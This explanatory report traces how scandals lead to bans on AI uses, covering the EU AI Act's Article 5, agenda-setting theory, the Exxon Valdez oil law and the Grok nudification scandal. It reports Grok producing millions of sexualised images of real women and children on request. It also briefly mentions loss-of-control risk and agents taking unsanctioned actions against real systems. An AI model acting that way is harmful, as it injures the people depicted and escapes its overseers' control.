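# How public incidents reshape lists of prohibited AI uses

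## What lists of prohibited AI uses are and how they change

A list of prohibited AI uses is a set of legal rules that ban certain AI systems, or certain uses of them, outright. The best-known example is Article 5 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which originally banned eight practices, including some forms of social scoring and building face-recognition databases from photographs gathered in bulk online. Most other countries spread their bans across criminal codes, online-safety laws and, in the United States, state statutes. Several recent additions to these rules came soon after a public scandal. This raises the question of whether the rules will also address dangers that have not yet hurt anyone, which include some of the gravest risks that researchers attribute to AI.

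### Prohibitions and duties

The AI Act contains both prohibitions and duties to assess, disclose or reduce risks. A system that screens job applicants is high-risk under the Act, so a company may sell it only on conditions such as documentation, testing and human oversight. A system that reads employees' emotions from their faces is unlawful however well it works, unless it serves a medical or safety purpose. García Majado (2025) points out in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* that a banned system and a high-risk system that fails its checks can look the same from outside, because both stay off the market. But the maker of the high-risk system, unlike the maker of the banned one, can correct the fault and try again.

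*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a research workshop, traces the idea of banning some uses outright to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable whatever the safeguards. Campaigners who want similar treatment for AI use the term "red lines" for uses or behaviours that governments should never permit.

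Prohibitions also differ in what they forbid. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, sorted the bans they found outside the United States and China into three kinds:

- A use prohibition forbids a particular application, whatever else the system can do. The ban on emotion recognition at work is one.
- A capability prohibition forbids a system that is able to do something, whether or not anyone has yet done it. A rule against releasing any model that can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus would be one.
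- An outcome prohibition forbids a harmful result, whatever the design or intent. A rule that no AI service may produce sexual images of children, however the image comes about, would be one.

Whether a rule prohibits a capability, a use or an outcome determines when an authority can step in. It can check for a capability before release by testing the model. To enforce a use prohibition, it has to catch someone using AI in the forbidden way. To enforce an outcome prohibition, it has to learn that the harm has happened, which makes incident reports and liability important. Rules often combine these kinds. For example, the AI Act's ban on manipulative systems covers certain techniques, but only where they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to.

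### The eight practices in the original Article 5

The original Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025. For most of the practices it forbids anyone to sell, supply or use the system in the EU. The eight are:

1. Systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in a significantly harmful way.
2. Systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour, again with significant harm.
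3. Social scoring, where a rating of someone's behaviour or personality leads to disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life.
4. Systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or from personality traits.
5. Systems that create or expand face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping (automatic bulk copying) of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage.
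6. Systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.
7. Systems that use biometric data, such as measurements of a face, to infer an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation.
8. Live biometric identification by police in public places, such as face recognition on street cameras, except to find certain victims or missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in serious crimes.

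A company that breaks one of these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The list is narrower than it looks. García Majado treats only the bans on crime prediction, face scraping, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation as absolute, meaning that they don't depend on the system having a particular effect, and even some of those have exceptions. The others are conditional. To enforce them, an authority may have to show what a system was for, or that harm was likely, and both are harder to prove than a past event. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and European companies may still sell banned systems abroad, although Parliament tried to stop such exports.

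### Which bans answered a scandal

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021 with four of the eight bans: manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring and live biometric identification. The European Parliament added the other four in June 2023, when it adopted its position. The vote was 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates*. The member governments in the Council proposed changes to existing bans but no new ones.

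Face scraping is the prohibited use most clearly linked to a scandal. The American company Clearview AI copied photographs of faces from across the web and sold police forces a tool to search them. In October 2021 Parliament passed a non-binding resolution on police use of AI. Paragraph 28 recommended banning law enforcement from using private databases like Clearview's, according to Reclaim Your Face, a campaign against biometric surveillance. Italy's data protection authority fined the company €20 million in February 2022, and France's fined it the same amount that October. Parliament's ban on scraping followed eight months later.

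The order of events fits, and the company's name came up in Parliament's debate, but the affair didn't make scraping unlawful. Both authorities acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which already covered it. The new ban added a flat prohibition. The Future of Privacy Forum explains in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that EU data protection rules for police can permit very intrusive practices if they are necessary and proportionate, while the scraping ban applies without that test and has no police exception. The Forum also finds that the ban covers creating or expanding a database but does not seem to cover police searches of an existing one. If so, the collection that caused the scandal could stay in use.

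Commentators often link the ban on social scoring to reports about China's social credit system, a patchwork of official blacklists and local rating schemes. The resemblance is obvious, but a link is harder to document. The ban names no country, and García Majado's history of the drafting mentions China only as a customer for European face-analysis tools. *EP Resolution on AI in Criminal Law and Policing*, published by eucrim, notes that Parliament supported a ban on mass scoring in October 2021, but the Commission had already proposed one six months earlier. If the reports from China did prompt the ban, it was a precaution against a foreign practice spreading to Europe. The Commission's proposal covered only public authorities, and Parliament and the Council extended it to private companies.

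Four other bans concern tools that already existed and that critics opposed on principle. Parliament's broad ban on predictive policing shrank to cover only predictions about individuals that rest solely on profiling, which García Majado attributes to some member states already running such systems. The official reasons for the ban on emotion recognition were weak science and the imbalance of power between employer and worker or school and pupil. García Majado objects that both reasons apply at least as strongly to police and border control, where the practice remains outside the ban. The digital rights network EDRi helped lead an organised campaign against live face recognition, and its *European Parliament calls loud and clear for a ban* welcomed the amendments that went furthest. The same set of parliamentary amendments added biometric categorisation. Individual abuses may well have contributed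 to these campaigns, but none of the four bans traces back to a single event the way the scraping ban does.

Lawmakers seem to have banned manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people in anticipation of harm. García Majado's example of a manipulative system, a chatbot that gets people to reveal their passwords, is an illustration rather than an actual case. Lawmakers can evidently ban uses without waiting for a scandal, at least when they are writing a whole new law and have years to do it.

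### Countries without a single list

Few countries have copied the EU's format, so Schwab and colleagues had to look for bans in any kind of legal instrument, including criminal law. They found bans most concentrated in countries whose existing law already had a place for them, chiefly criminal law and online-safety regulation. Among countries with only a handful of bans, some had written them into a criminal statute and others into a non-binding security guide. Chile's bans existed only in a bill that had not passed. In the United States, Congress has passed no counterpart to Article 5, and much of the lawmaking falls to state legislatures.

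Such scattered rules can still work much like a list. If someone makes a fake nude of a classmate, for example, a criminal law may punish them, an online-safety law may force the platform to remove the picture, and a separate statute may bar companies from offering the tool. Together these laws do much of what an entry in Article 5 does, but nobody has compiled them, so nobody is responsible for checking the whole set for gaps.

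Even in the EU, Article 5 is not a complete list of prohibited uses, because other prohibitions in EU law still apply. Spain's data protection authority, for example, relied on the GDPR to penalise the supermarket chain Mercadona for using face recognition to keep out people under restraining orders. Article 5's ban on live identification does not cover this practice because the ban applies only to law enforcement.

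### How a list changes

The most direct way to change a list of prohibited AI uses is for a legislature to amend it. In the EU, this requires a Commission proposal and agreement between Parliament and Council. The original AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to adoption, but legislators can move faster. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

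A scheduled review can also recommend a change. Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to assess the list of prohibited practices once a year and send its findings to Parliament and the Council. The journalist Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* that the Commission had missed the first deadline, in August 2025. The report, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (European Commission, 2026), came out in May 2026 and set two conditions for reopening the list. A new or emerging practice that no current ban covers must undermine EU values or fundamental rights, and other EU law must leave a gap. For evidence, the Commission consulted member states and the public and searched databases of AI incidents.

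Only new legislation can change Article 5, so a review can't do it alone. The list of high-risk uses is easier to change because the Commission can add to it through delegated acts, a quicker procedure that relies on a limited power granted by the legislators. García Majado thinks a similar power over the prohibited list would have been better, since the ordinary process is slow and people go unprotected in the meantime. But a ban removes a product from the market altogether, and many people would want elected legislators to make that decision.

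An authority can also block a product under powers it already has, without new legislation. In February 2022, Italy's data protection authority fined Clearview, barred it from collecting or processing further data on people in Italy, and ordered it to erase what it held. But such an order binds only one company in one country. France's authority had to open its own case, and the Dutch authority fined Clearview another €30 million in September 2024, more than two years after the Italian order. These cases don't change the list of prohibited uses, though a run of them can give legislators a ready-made description of what to ban.

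### Incidents, near misses, salience and catastrophic risk

An incident, broadly, is an event in which an AI system reportedly caused harm or nearly did. Legal definitions are narrower. The AI Act, as quoted in draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), defines a serious incident as an event or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of several listed harms, such as a death or serious damage to someone's health. Public databases use looser definitions. Schwab and colleagues cite figures showing that one of these databases, the AI Incident Database, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. They treat such counts as a sign of a rising trend, not a full picture.

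A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Engineers in other fields learn a great deal from near misses, but AI law mostly ignores them. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the EU's Act with California's 2025 law on the most advanced models that found no duty to report near misses. There are events that such reports could cover. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed nineteen events, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

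Salience is the amount of attention that the public, the press and politicians give an issue at a given time. It may not match the size of the harm. A single case with a named victim and a picture can dominate the news for weeks, while a larger harm spread thinly across many people may get little coverage.

Catastrophic risk means the possibility of an event that causes very many deaths or comparable damage. Two examples recur in the policy literature on AI. One is uplift, where a system makes it significantly easier for someone to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is loss of control, which Schwab and colleagues define to include systems that people cannot reliably correct, interrupt or shut down, that resist oversight, or that repeatedly improve themselves. Neither kind of catastrophe has happened, so any attention these risks get comes from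 forecasts, test results and expert warnings.

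## How a public incident becomes a prohibition

Political scientists have long studied why governments act on some problems but not on others that are just as serious. Most of their evidence comes from the United States, and from fields such as pollution, natural disasters and nuclear power. Their work still helps to explain how scandals lead to bans on AI uses, because legislators everywhere have more problems than they have time to address. An incident draws their attention to one problem for a while. Whether a law follows depends largely on what other people have already prepared.

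### Why attention rises and falls

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which public interest in a problem rises and falls. At first, only experts and interest groups worry about the problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and politicians promise a quick solution. People gradually discover that a real solution would cost a lot of money and take away benefits many of them enjoy. They get discouraged or bored, and by then another issue has usually taken over the headlines. The problem returns to the news only now and then, but the agencies and programmes that governments set up when interest peaked usually survive.

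Downs added that conditions are usually much worse before the public notices a problem than when the alarm begins. He had racism, poverty and malnutrition in mind. If he was right, the date of a law is a poor guide to when the problem was most serious. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) later tested part of his account and found that organisational activity peaked either when public concern was highest or just after. That fits the idea that governments have only a short time to act.

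Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explained how alarm spreads after a striking event. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example, a mental shortcut called the availability heuristic. Those who know little about the risk adopt what others seem to believe, and some who have doubts keep quiet to avoid disapproval. Each new expression of concern makes the danger easier to call to mind, and therefore more believable. Kuran and Sunstein call this self-reinforcing process an availability cascade. The people who try to start one, whom they call availability entrepreneurs, may work for a campaign group, a company or the government.

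Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside more than 21,000 tons of buried chemical waste. Local newspapers began reporting residents' fears after the canal overflowed in 1976. A resident, Lois Gibbs, organised petitions and protests and appeared on national television, and President Carter declared an emergency in 1978. By 1980, 80 per cent of Americans polled wanted prompt federal action on abandoned waste sites. Congress passed the Superfund law that year, with $1.6 billion to spend over five years. Yet on the evidence available to Kuran and Sunstein in 1999, nobody had proved that the contamination ever posed a significant risk to the residents.

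Kuran and Sunstein accept that such campaigns can do good by drawing attention to a neglected problem. To limit the damage from mistaken ones, they propose peer review of the science, cost-benefit analysis and better protection for civil servants from public pressure. Sunstein defended this kind of programme in later work, and Kahan, Slovic and colleagues objected to it in *Fear of Democracy* (2006). They argued that rules about risk also endorse one set of values over another, and that expert cost-benefit analysis hides this. The disagreement matters for AI bans because someone who wants to outlaw fake nudes may care mainly about consent and dignity, which a count of injuries would miss.

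### From attention to law

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon divided policymaking into three "streams" that run mostly independently. The problem stream consists of conditions that people come to see as needing government action. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) lists major events among the things that can bring a condition into this stream. The policy stream consists of proposals, which specialists draft, criticise and revise, often for years. The politics stream includes the public mood, elections, pressure from interest groups and changes of officials.

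A policy window opens when the three streams come together. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, who have updated Kingdon's theory, describe it as an often fleeting opportunity. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that most windows close before anyone can use them. Attention can move to a different problem before policymakers have time to work out a solution from scratch, so somebody usually has to write one in advance. Kingdon called these people policy entrepreneurs. They may keep a favourite proposal for years while waiting for a problem to attach it to.

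Thomas Birkland studied incidents that create openings for new policy, which he calls focusing events. A focusing event is sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign that worse harm is possible, and the public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and finds that similar amounts of damage had very different political effects. Earthquakes did more than hurricanes to put prevention on Congress's agenda. Seismologists and engineers were already organised and had proposals for research and safer buildings ready after an earthquake. Hurricanes had no comparable group of experts, and debate after a hurricane was mostly about relief for the victims.

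Oil spills helped environmental groups, which could point to blackened beaches and demand changes they already wanted. Nuclear power also had many organised groups, but they were deadlocked. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania attracted enormous attention, but critics took it as proof that reactors were dangerous, while the industry stressed that the safety systems had contained the damage. An organised policy community, meaning the officials, experts, companies and campaigners who work on an issue, therefore seems necessary but not sufficient. Somebody has to explain what the event means and have a proposal ready, and opponents must be too weak to block it. In *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, a later review with Kathryn Schwaeble, Birkland emphasised that focusing events work differently at different times and in different fields.

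Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones looked at much longer periods in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) and found that policy on an issue tends to stay almost the same for years or decades, then change a great deal in a short time. During the stable periods, a small group of agencies, legislative committees and companies controls the issue, helped by a favourable public image of what they do. Baumgartner and Jones call this a policy monopoly. It breaks down when the image turns bad and opponents take the issue to a court, a state government or a different committee. American nuclear power had lost much of its good image before 1979, so its policy monopoly was already weakening when the Three Mile Island accident happened. An incident can therefore get credit for a change that was already well under way.

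### Five steps from incident to prohibition

Taken together, these theories suggest that an incident has to go through five steps to become a prohibition. None of the authors lists them in quite this form, and they don't have to happen in order, since the bill and the text often exist before the incident.

1. A visible harm hurts people whom the public can identify. The process stops here if the harm is spread thinly over many people, if it happens far away, or if victims are too afraid or ashamed to speak. A near miss usually stops here as well, because it leaves no victims.
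2. The public finds someone to blame. A company that sold a dangerous product gives legislators a target. After a hurricane nobody seems responsible for the storm itself, and politicians tend to compensate the victims and leave the rules alone. A company may also persuade people that the fault lies with a few malicious customers.
3. Officials admit publicly that the law has a gap. If a regulator can punish the culprit under existing law, the pressure for a new one drops. It may not disappear, though. Privacy authorities fined Clearview under the GDPR, and the European Parliament still voted for a flat ban on face scraping.
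4. A bill that is already moving through the legislature can carry the change. The EU's ban on nudification tools, which followed a scandal over the chatbot Grok, became law inside a package that amended the AI Act for other reasons. Without such a bill, supporters have to start from the beginning and compete for legislators' time. Even with one, negotiators may drop the addition to save the rest.
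5. Someone has a text ready to insert. The process stops if the people who want a ban have no draft, or have several and can't agree on one before attention moves on.

This process probably favours prohibitions over other rules. A ban can fit into a paragraph of someone else's bill, whereas a duty to test or document a system needs technical standards and a regulator with enough staff to check compliance. A ban on something that few people will publicly defend also has few visible drawbacks, so its supporters may never face the stage of Downs's cycle in which the public discovers the drawbacks of a solution and loses interest.

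### The Exxon Valdez and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990

The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, on 24 March 1989 and spilled almost 11 million gallons of oil. *30 Years Ago*, a timeline by the US ocean and weather agency NOAA, describes the spill as the country's largest at the time. Americans saw oil-covered birds and beaches on television, and local fishermen lost their income.

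The size of the spill alone can't explain the reaction. Walter B. Jones, who chaired the House committee responsible for shipping, listed earlier and much larger spills in *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (1989). The Amoco Cadiz lost 68 million gallons off Brittany in 1978, and the Ixtoc I oil well leaked at least 125 million gallons into the Bay of Campeche, off Mexico, from 1979. Neither led Congress to pass a comprehensive law, and both happened in other countries' waters.

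Blame was easy to assign because Exxon owned the ship and prosecutors accused its captain of being drunk on duty, although a jury later acquitted him of that charge. The gap in the law was also obvious. Jones reported that the main federal clean-up fund held $7.3 million in June 1989, when Exxon had already spent more than $200 million on the clean-up. A patchwork of federal and state laws covered different ships, pipelines and kinds of damage.

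The Attorney General's office had sent Congress a study and a draft bill in July 1975, and the House committee had approved a version in every Congress since. The full House passed one in five of those Congresses, including by 322 votes to 59 in 1977 and 288 to 11 in 1980. The Senate passed its own versions twice, but the two chambers could not agree on whether federal law should override the states' own clean-up funds and liability laws.

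Supporters also tried to attach the bill to other legislation. In 1980 they added it to what became the Superfund law, which Jones called the "fast train" because of the publicity around Love Canal. Negotiators removed the oil provisions in return for a promise of quick action in the next Congress. The Republicans then won the Senate, so the senators who had made the promise could no longer keep it, and the new Reagan administration opposed the bill until 1984. Negotiators removed oil provisions from two more bills in 1986. One of those bills kept a tax of 1.3 cents per barrel to pay for a compensation fund, but the tax could start only if Congress passed the rest of the scheme by a deadline, which it later moved to the end of 1990.

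Jones introduced the bill again, as H.R. 1465, on 16 March 1989, eight days before the Exxon Valdez ran aground. The Senate passed its own version on 4 August, and in November the House passed H.R. 1465 by 375 votes to 5. Then the bill stalled again. Crow (1990), in *Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers*, reported in June that little had happened since the two chambers began trying to reconcile their texts, and thought that new tanker accidents off New York and Galveston might push lawmakers to act. NOAA's timeline lists ten further spills between the Exxon Valdez grounding and the final law. Both chambers approved the final text with no votes against, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on 18 August 1990.

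That was almost seventeen months after the spill. Mulkern (2010), in *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?*, notes that both political parties, the oil industry, and environmental groups all agreed that some law was necessary. All five steps had happened within weeks, but the law could still have failed if attention had moved elsewhere. Further spills probably kept attention on the issue.

### When crises produce good rules

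Governments have long written safety laws after disasters. *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014) gives nineteenth-century examples, such as the railway accidents that led to mandatory safety equipment. *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) collects ten case studies on offshore oil, nuclear power and finance. Government responses in these cases ranged from cosmetic measures that disguised inaction to stronger incentives, more transparency, reorganised agencies and tighter standards.

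The same event could also lead countries in opposite directions. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, Germany decided to close all its reactors, while France kept most of its own running. What a government learns from a crisis evidently depends largely on its existing politics and institutions. According to a chapter on offshore oil in the Nordic countries, much of the credit there belongs to a regulator that worked on safety before accidents as well as after them.

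The editors recommend that governments keep permanent expert bodies to investigate the causes of a crisis and propose reforms. Two American cases illustrate the reasoning. Alaska's governor appointed a commission after the Exxon Valdez spill, and *The Oil Pollution Act Of 1990*, a legal history, reports that Congress adopted almost all of its recommendations. Negotiations in Washington were slow enough to give the commission time to be useful. In the Love Canal case, somebody leaked a study of residents' chromosomes to the press before the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could have it reviewed, and scientists later discredited it. Congress passed Superfund in the year of the leak, but the EPA did not finish its own survey, with 6,000 samples of soil, air and water, until 1982.

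There is a conflict between writing a rule while people still care and writing it once investigators know what went wrong. The conflict eases if specialists have already debated a draft for years, because legislators can then act quickly without having to invent a rule. This works only if the draft addresses the kind of problem the incident exposed, and a draft chosen just because it was available may solve a different one.

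### Did the incident cause the law?

An incident caused a law if no similar law would have passed without it in the foreseeable future. It only accelerated the law if legislators would have passed something similar fairly soon anyway. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the incident, but several kinds of evidence help:

- Drafts from before the incident reveal which parts of the law already existed.
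- A bill's history shows whether it was advancing or stuck, and whether the people blocking it changed their position after the incident.
- Earlier incidents of the same kind, if they led to nothing, suggest that something else must also have changed.
- Other countries or states that had no such incident may have adopted the same rule at about the same time, which would point to a common trend.

One incident can speed up one provision of a law and create another, so it helps to consider each provision separately. The Oil Pollution Act is a good example. Readers can compare its main provisions before and after the spill using the tanker liability limits in Environment Hawaii's *Congress Gets Tough On Spillers* and Jones's history of the earlier bills.

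| Provision | Before the spill | In the 1990 Act | Effect of the spill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation fund that the oil industry pays for | In House bills since 1976; up to $500 million per spill in the Senate's 1986 bill | Up to $1 billion per spill | Got an old idea passed, probably with more money |
| Liability limit for a tanker of 100,000 gross tons | $15 million in law; $60 million in the House's 1987 bill | $120 million | Probably raised the limit |
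| State liability laws | House bills overrode them; the Senate's 1986 bill did not | States keep their own laws | Helped to end the deadlock, on the states' terms |
| Single-hull tankers | Legal | Banned in stages | Probably caused the ban |
| Prince William Sound | Open to tankers | Closed to any tanker that spilled over a million gallons after 22 March 1989 | Caused the ban |

The last provision is a prohibition in the strict sense, and Congress tailored it so closely to the spill that its practical effect was to keep the Exxon Valdez itself out of Alaska's damaged waters. The spill got the compensation scheme passed but had almost no influence on its content. Jones wrote in the summer of 1989 that H.R. 1465 looked in many respects "a lot like the bills of previous years".

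The spill probably caused the law to pass when it did, although specialists had long since settled most of its contents. The scheme might have passed soon anyway, since the White House no longer opposed it and the statute book already contained a tax to pay for it. But the bill had failed for fourteen years, and the dispute over state laws was as bitter as ever. In June 1989, three months after the spill, the House committee was still voting to override many of those laws.

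The effect of publicity is less clear in the case of Love Canal. The EPA was already drafting an ambitious law on hazardous waste before the story became national news in 1978. Kuran and Sunstein nevertheless judge that the publicity was crucial to the law's passage. Since the draft had not spent years failing in Congress, there is less evidence that it would have failed without the publicity. The safest conclusion is that Love Canal sped up a federal law on waste sites and made it a higher political priority. The publicity also drew Congress away from oil spills in 1980, and coastal communities waited another ten years for their law.

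## The Grok image scandal and the European Union's ban on nudification tools

Nudification tools, which turn a picture of a real person into a realistic nude or sexual image, existed for years before the EU banned them. The original Article 5 did not mention them, and EU law dealt with deepfakes only indirectly, through privacy and transparency rules, as Euronews (2026) explains. The law changed in 2026, after Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of sexualised pictures of women and children on the social network X. xAI also owns X, so the same company made and published the images.

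### Grok's image editor and xAI's restrictions

Anyone on X can mention Grok's public account in a reply to someone else's post, and Grok answers in the same thread. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European research group AI Forensics, reports that during December 2025 users increasingly replied to photographs of women by asking Grok to put them in a bikini. In late December X added a feature for altering pictures, and within days *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that people were using it on a mass scale.

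The number of Grok images on X rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared one of himself in a bikini. In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million between that day and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

Users mostly called on Grok in replies to other people's posts. For *Grok Unleashed*, AI Forensics' first report on the affair, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 mentions of Grok from 25 December to 1 January. About 95 per cent were replies, nearly all to someone else's post, and at least a quarter of the mentions asked for an image. In the cases Bouchaud describes, teenagers, mostly girls, posted pictures of themselves with harmless requests, such as to appear as a ballerina, and men then asked Grok to sexualise the same pictures. Grok did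 so without users having to trick it with special wording.

X at first blamed its users. On 3 January its safety team warned that people who prompted Grok for illegal material risked suspension and legal consequences, but it announced no change to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). (CSAM means child sexual abuse material.) X first restricted Grok on 8 or 9 January, when it limited image generation to paying subscribers. Verified users' share of the images then rose from 22 per cent to virtually all. AI Forensics objected that X had turned the restriction into a source of income and left the capability in place.

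On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also said it would block users from generating such pictures on X in countries where they are illegal (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). On 13 and 14 January the share of Grok's images that showed people in minimal attire was already below 10 per cent, down from about half, so xAI had probably started filtering before the announcement.

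These measures applied only to X. Users could still make sexual images in private on Grok's own website and app, and these were often far more explicit. AI Forensics analysed two thousand conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority involved nudity or sexual activity. Some showed politicians, and some showed people who appeared to be minors. The filters had a lasting effect. Months later, researchers told WIRED that Grok seemed to produce fewer "undress" images of real people, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. But users could still get graphic content by describing what they wanted indirectly.

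### How many images

Press figures for the scale of the scandal range from a few thousand images to three million. Most of them come from four counts. Bouchaud made one, and Conger and colleagues made another. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, made the third, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains how it worked. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, made the fourth, and her results appeared in Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

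| Count | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud, for AI Forensics | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53 per cent of images |
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to 8 or 9 January | People of any age or sex in sexual positions, underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or with sexual fluids | 65 per cent, or about 3 million images |
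| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41 per cent, or 1.8 million images |
| Oh | One 24-hour period in early January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | About 6,700 an hour |

The two large totals are compatible because CCDH included men and children, covered more days and used a broader definition. Its table, which The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces, lists 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, and CCDH extrapolated from the sample to all 4.6 million images that Grok made in the period. Random error is negligible in a sample this large, and the definition matters much more because it includes ordinary swimwear. CCDH also did not look at the prompts, so its total mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures of people who don't exist.

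The estimates for children are harder to interpret. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and the AI tool that sorted the pictures may also have made mistakes. Bouchaud's figure of 2 per cent covers all images in which someone looked 18 or younger, whatever they were wearing, although some news reports implied it was a share of the sexualised images. A manual search of that group found 30 pictures of girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young.

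Oh's figure of 6,700 images an hour caused the most confusion. Indicator reported it as the total for 24 hours. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) also gave it as a total and credited it to AI Forensics. The hourly figure is almost certainly right, because it works out at about 160,000 images a day, a third of the roughly 490,000 that Grok posted on an average day. A total of 6,700 a day would be little more than 1 per cent, far below what any of the samples found.

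None of the four counts separates nudity from swimwear, but the EU's ban covers only nudity.

### From a simplification bill to a ban

The EU was already working on a bill to amend the AI Act when the scandal broke. The Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, mainly to postpone the duties for high-risk systems and reduce paperwork. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, lists the proposal's main changes, none of which is a new prohibition. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical.

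The European Commission first responded to the scandal by using the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It ordered X to keep all internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. On 26 January it opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of Grok's functions, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). But AI Forensics pointed out that the law covered X and not Grok's own website and app, so pressure on X could simply push users to those. Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, saw the affair as a chance to test how well existing EU law worked.

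The AI Act offered little help. xAI had signed the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which commits signatories to identifying risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery, but a breach could at most prompt an investigation. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Parliament that the Commission was considering an explicit ban, European Newsroom reported. Then, in a letter to the Green MEP Sergey Lagodinsky that became public on 11 March, the Commission acknowledged that the existing prohibitions did not cover sexual deepfakes, according to Bertuzzi. Michael McNamara, one of the two MEPs in charge of the bill, later told Euronews that people perceived a "lacuna in the law" and saw the omnibus as an opportunity to fill it.

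By the time the letter came out, the member governments had already acted. France and Spain had argued for an explicit ban throughout the talks, and The Next Web reported that Germany and Slovakia joined them in threatening to block the whole package without one. The threat was credible because blocking a law in the Council takes at least four governments that together represent more than 35 per cent of the EU's population. France, Germany and Spain easily pass the population threshold, and Slovakia was the fourth government they needed.

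Delay would also have caused problems for everyone else. If the package failed, the high-risk duties would start as scheduled on 2 August 2026, even though the technical standards that companies needed to comply with them were not ready.

The Council added the ban at the last minute, on 10 March, and adopted its full position three days later. Centre-right and centre-left groups in Parliament agreed on a ban on 11 March. The two responsible committees approved the bill on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. Parliament and Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May, according to HumanXAI (2026). In June the full Parliament gave final approval by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The abstentions probably had more to do with the rest of the package than with the ban. In March, for example, the Greens had objected to looser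 rules for industrial AI. The Official Journal published the law on 24 July, less than seven months after Musk's bikini picture. It entered into force three days later, and the ban began to apply on 2 December.

### What the scandal caused

The scandal is very probably why this package includes the ban. The Commission's proposal had no such provision, and earlier abuse had not persuaded legislators to write one. The website Mr. Deepfakes hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, the year Parliament and Council were negotiating the original AI Act. In 2026, by contrast, the images appeared in public on a major platform, and there was a well-known company to blame.

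The EU might have banned nudification tools later even without the Grok scandal. Britain was planning its own ban, and the Commission's overdue review of the prohibited practices could have recommended one. But that recommendation would only have led to a new proposal, which would have needed its own negotiations. The scandal therefore brought the ban forward by at least a year or two, and quite possibly more.

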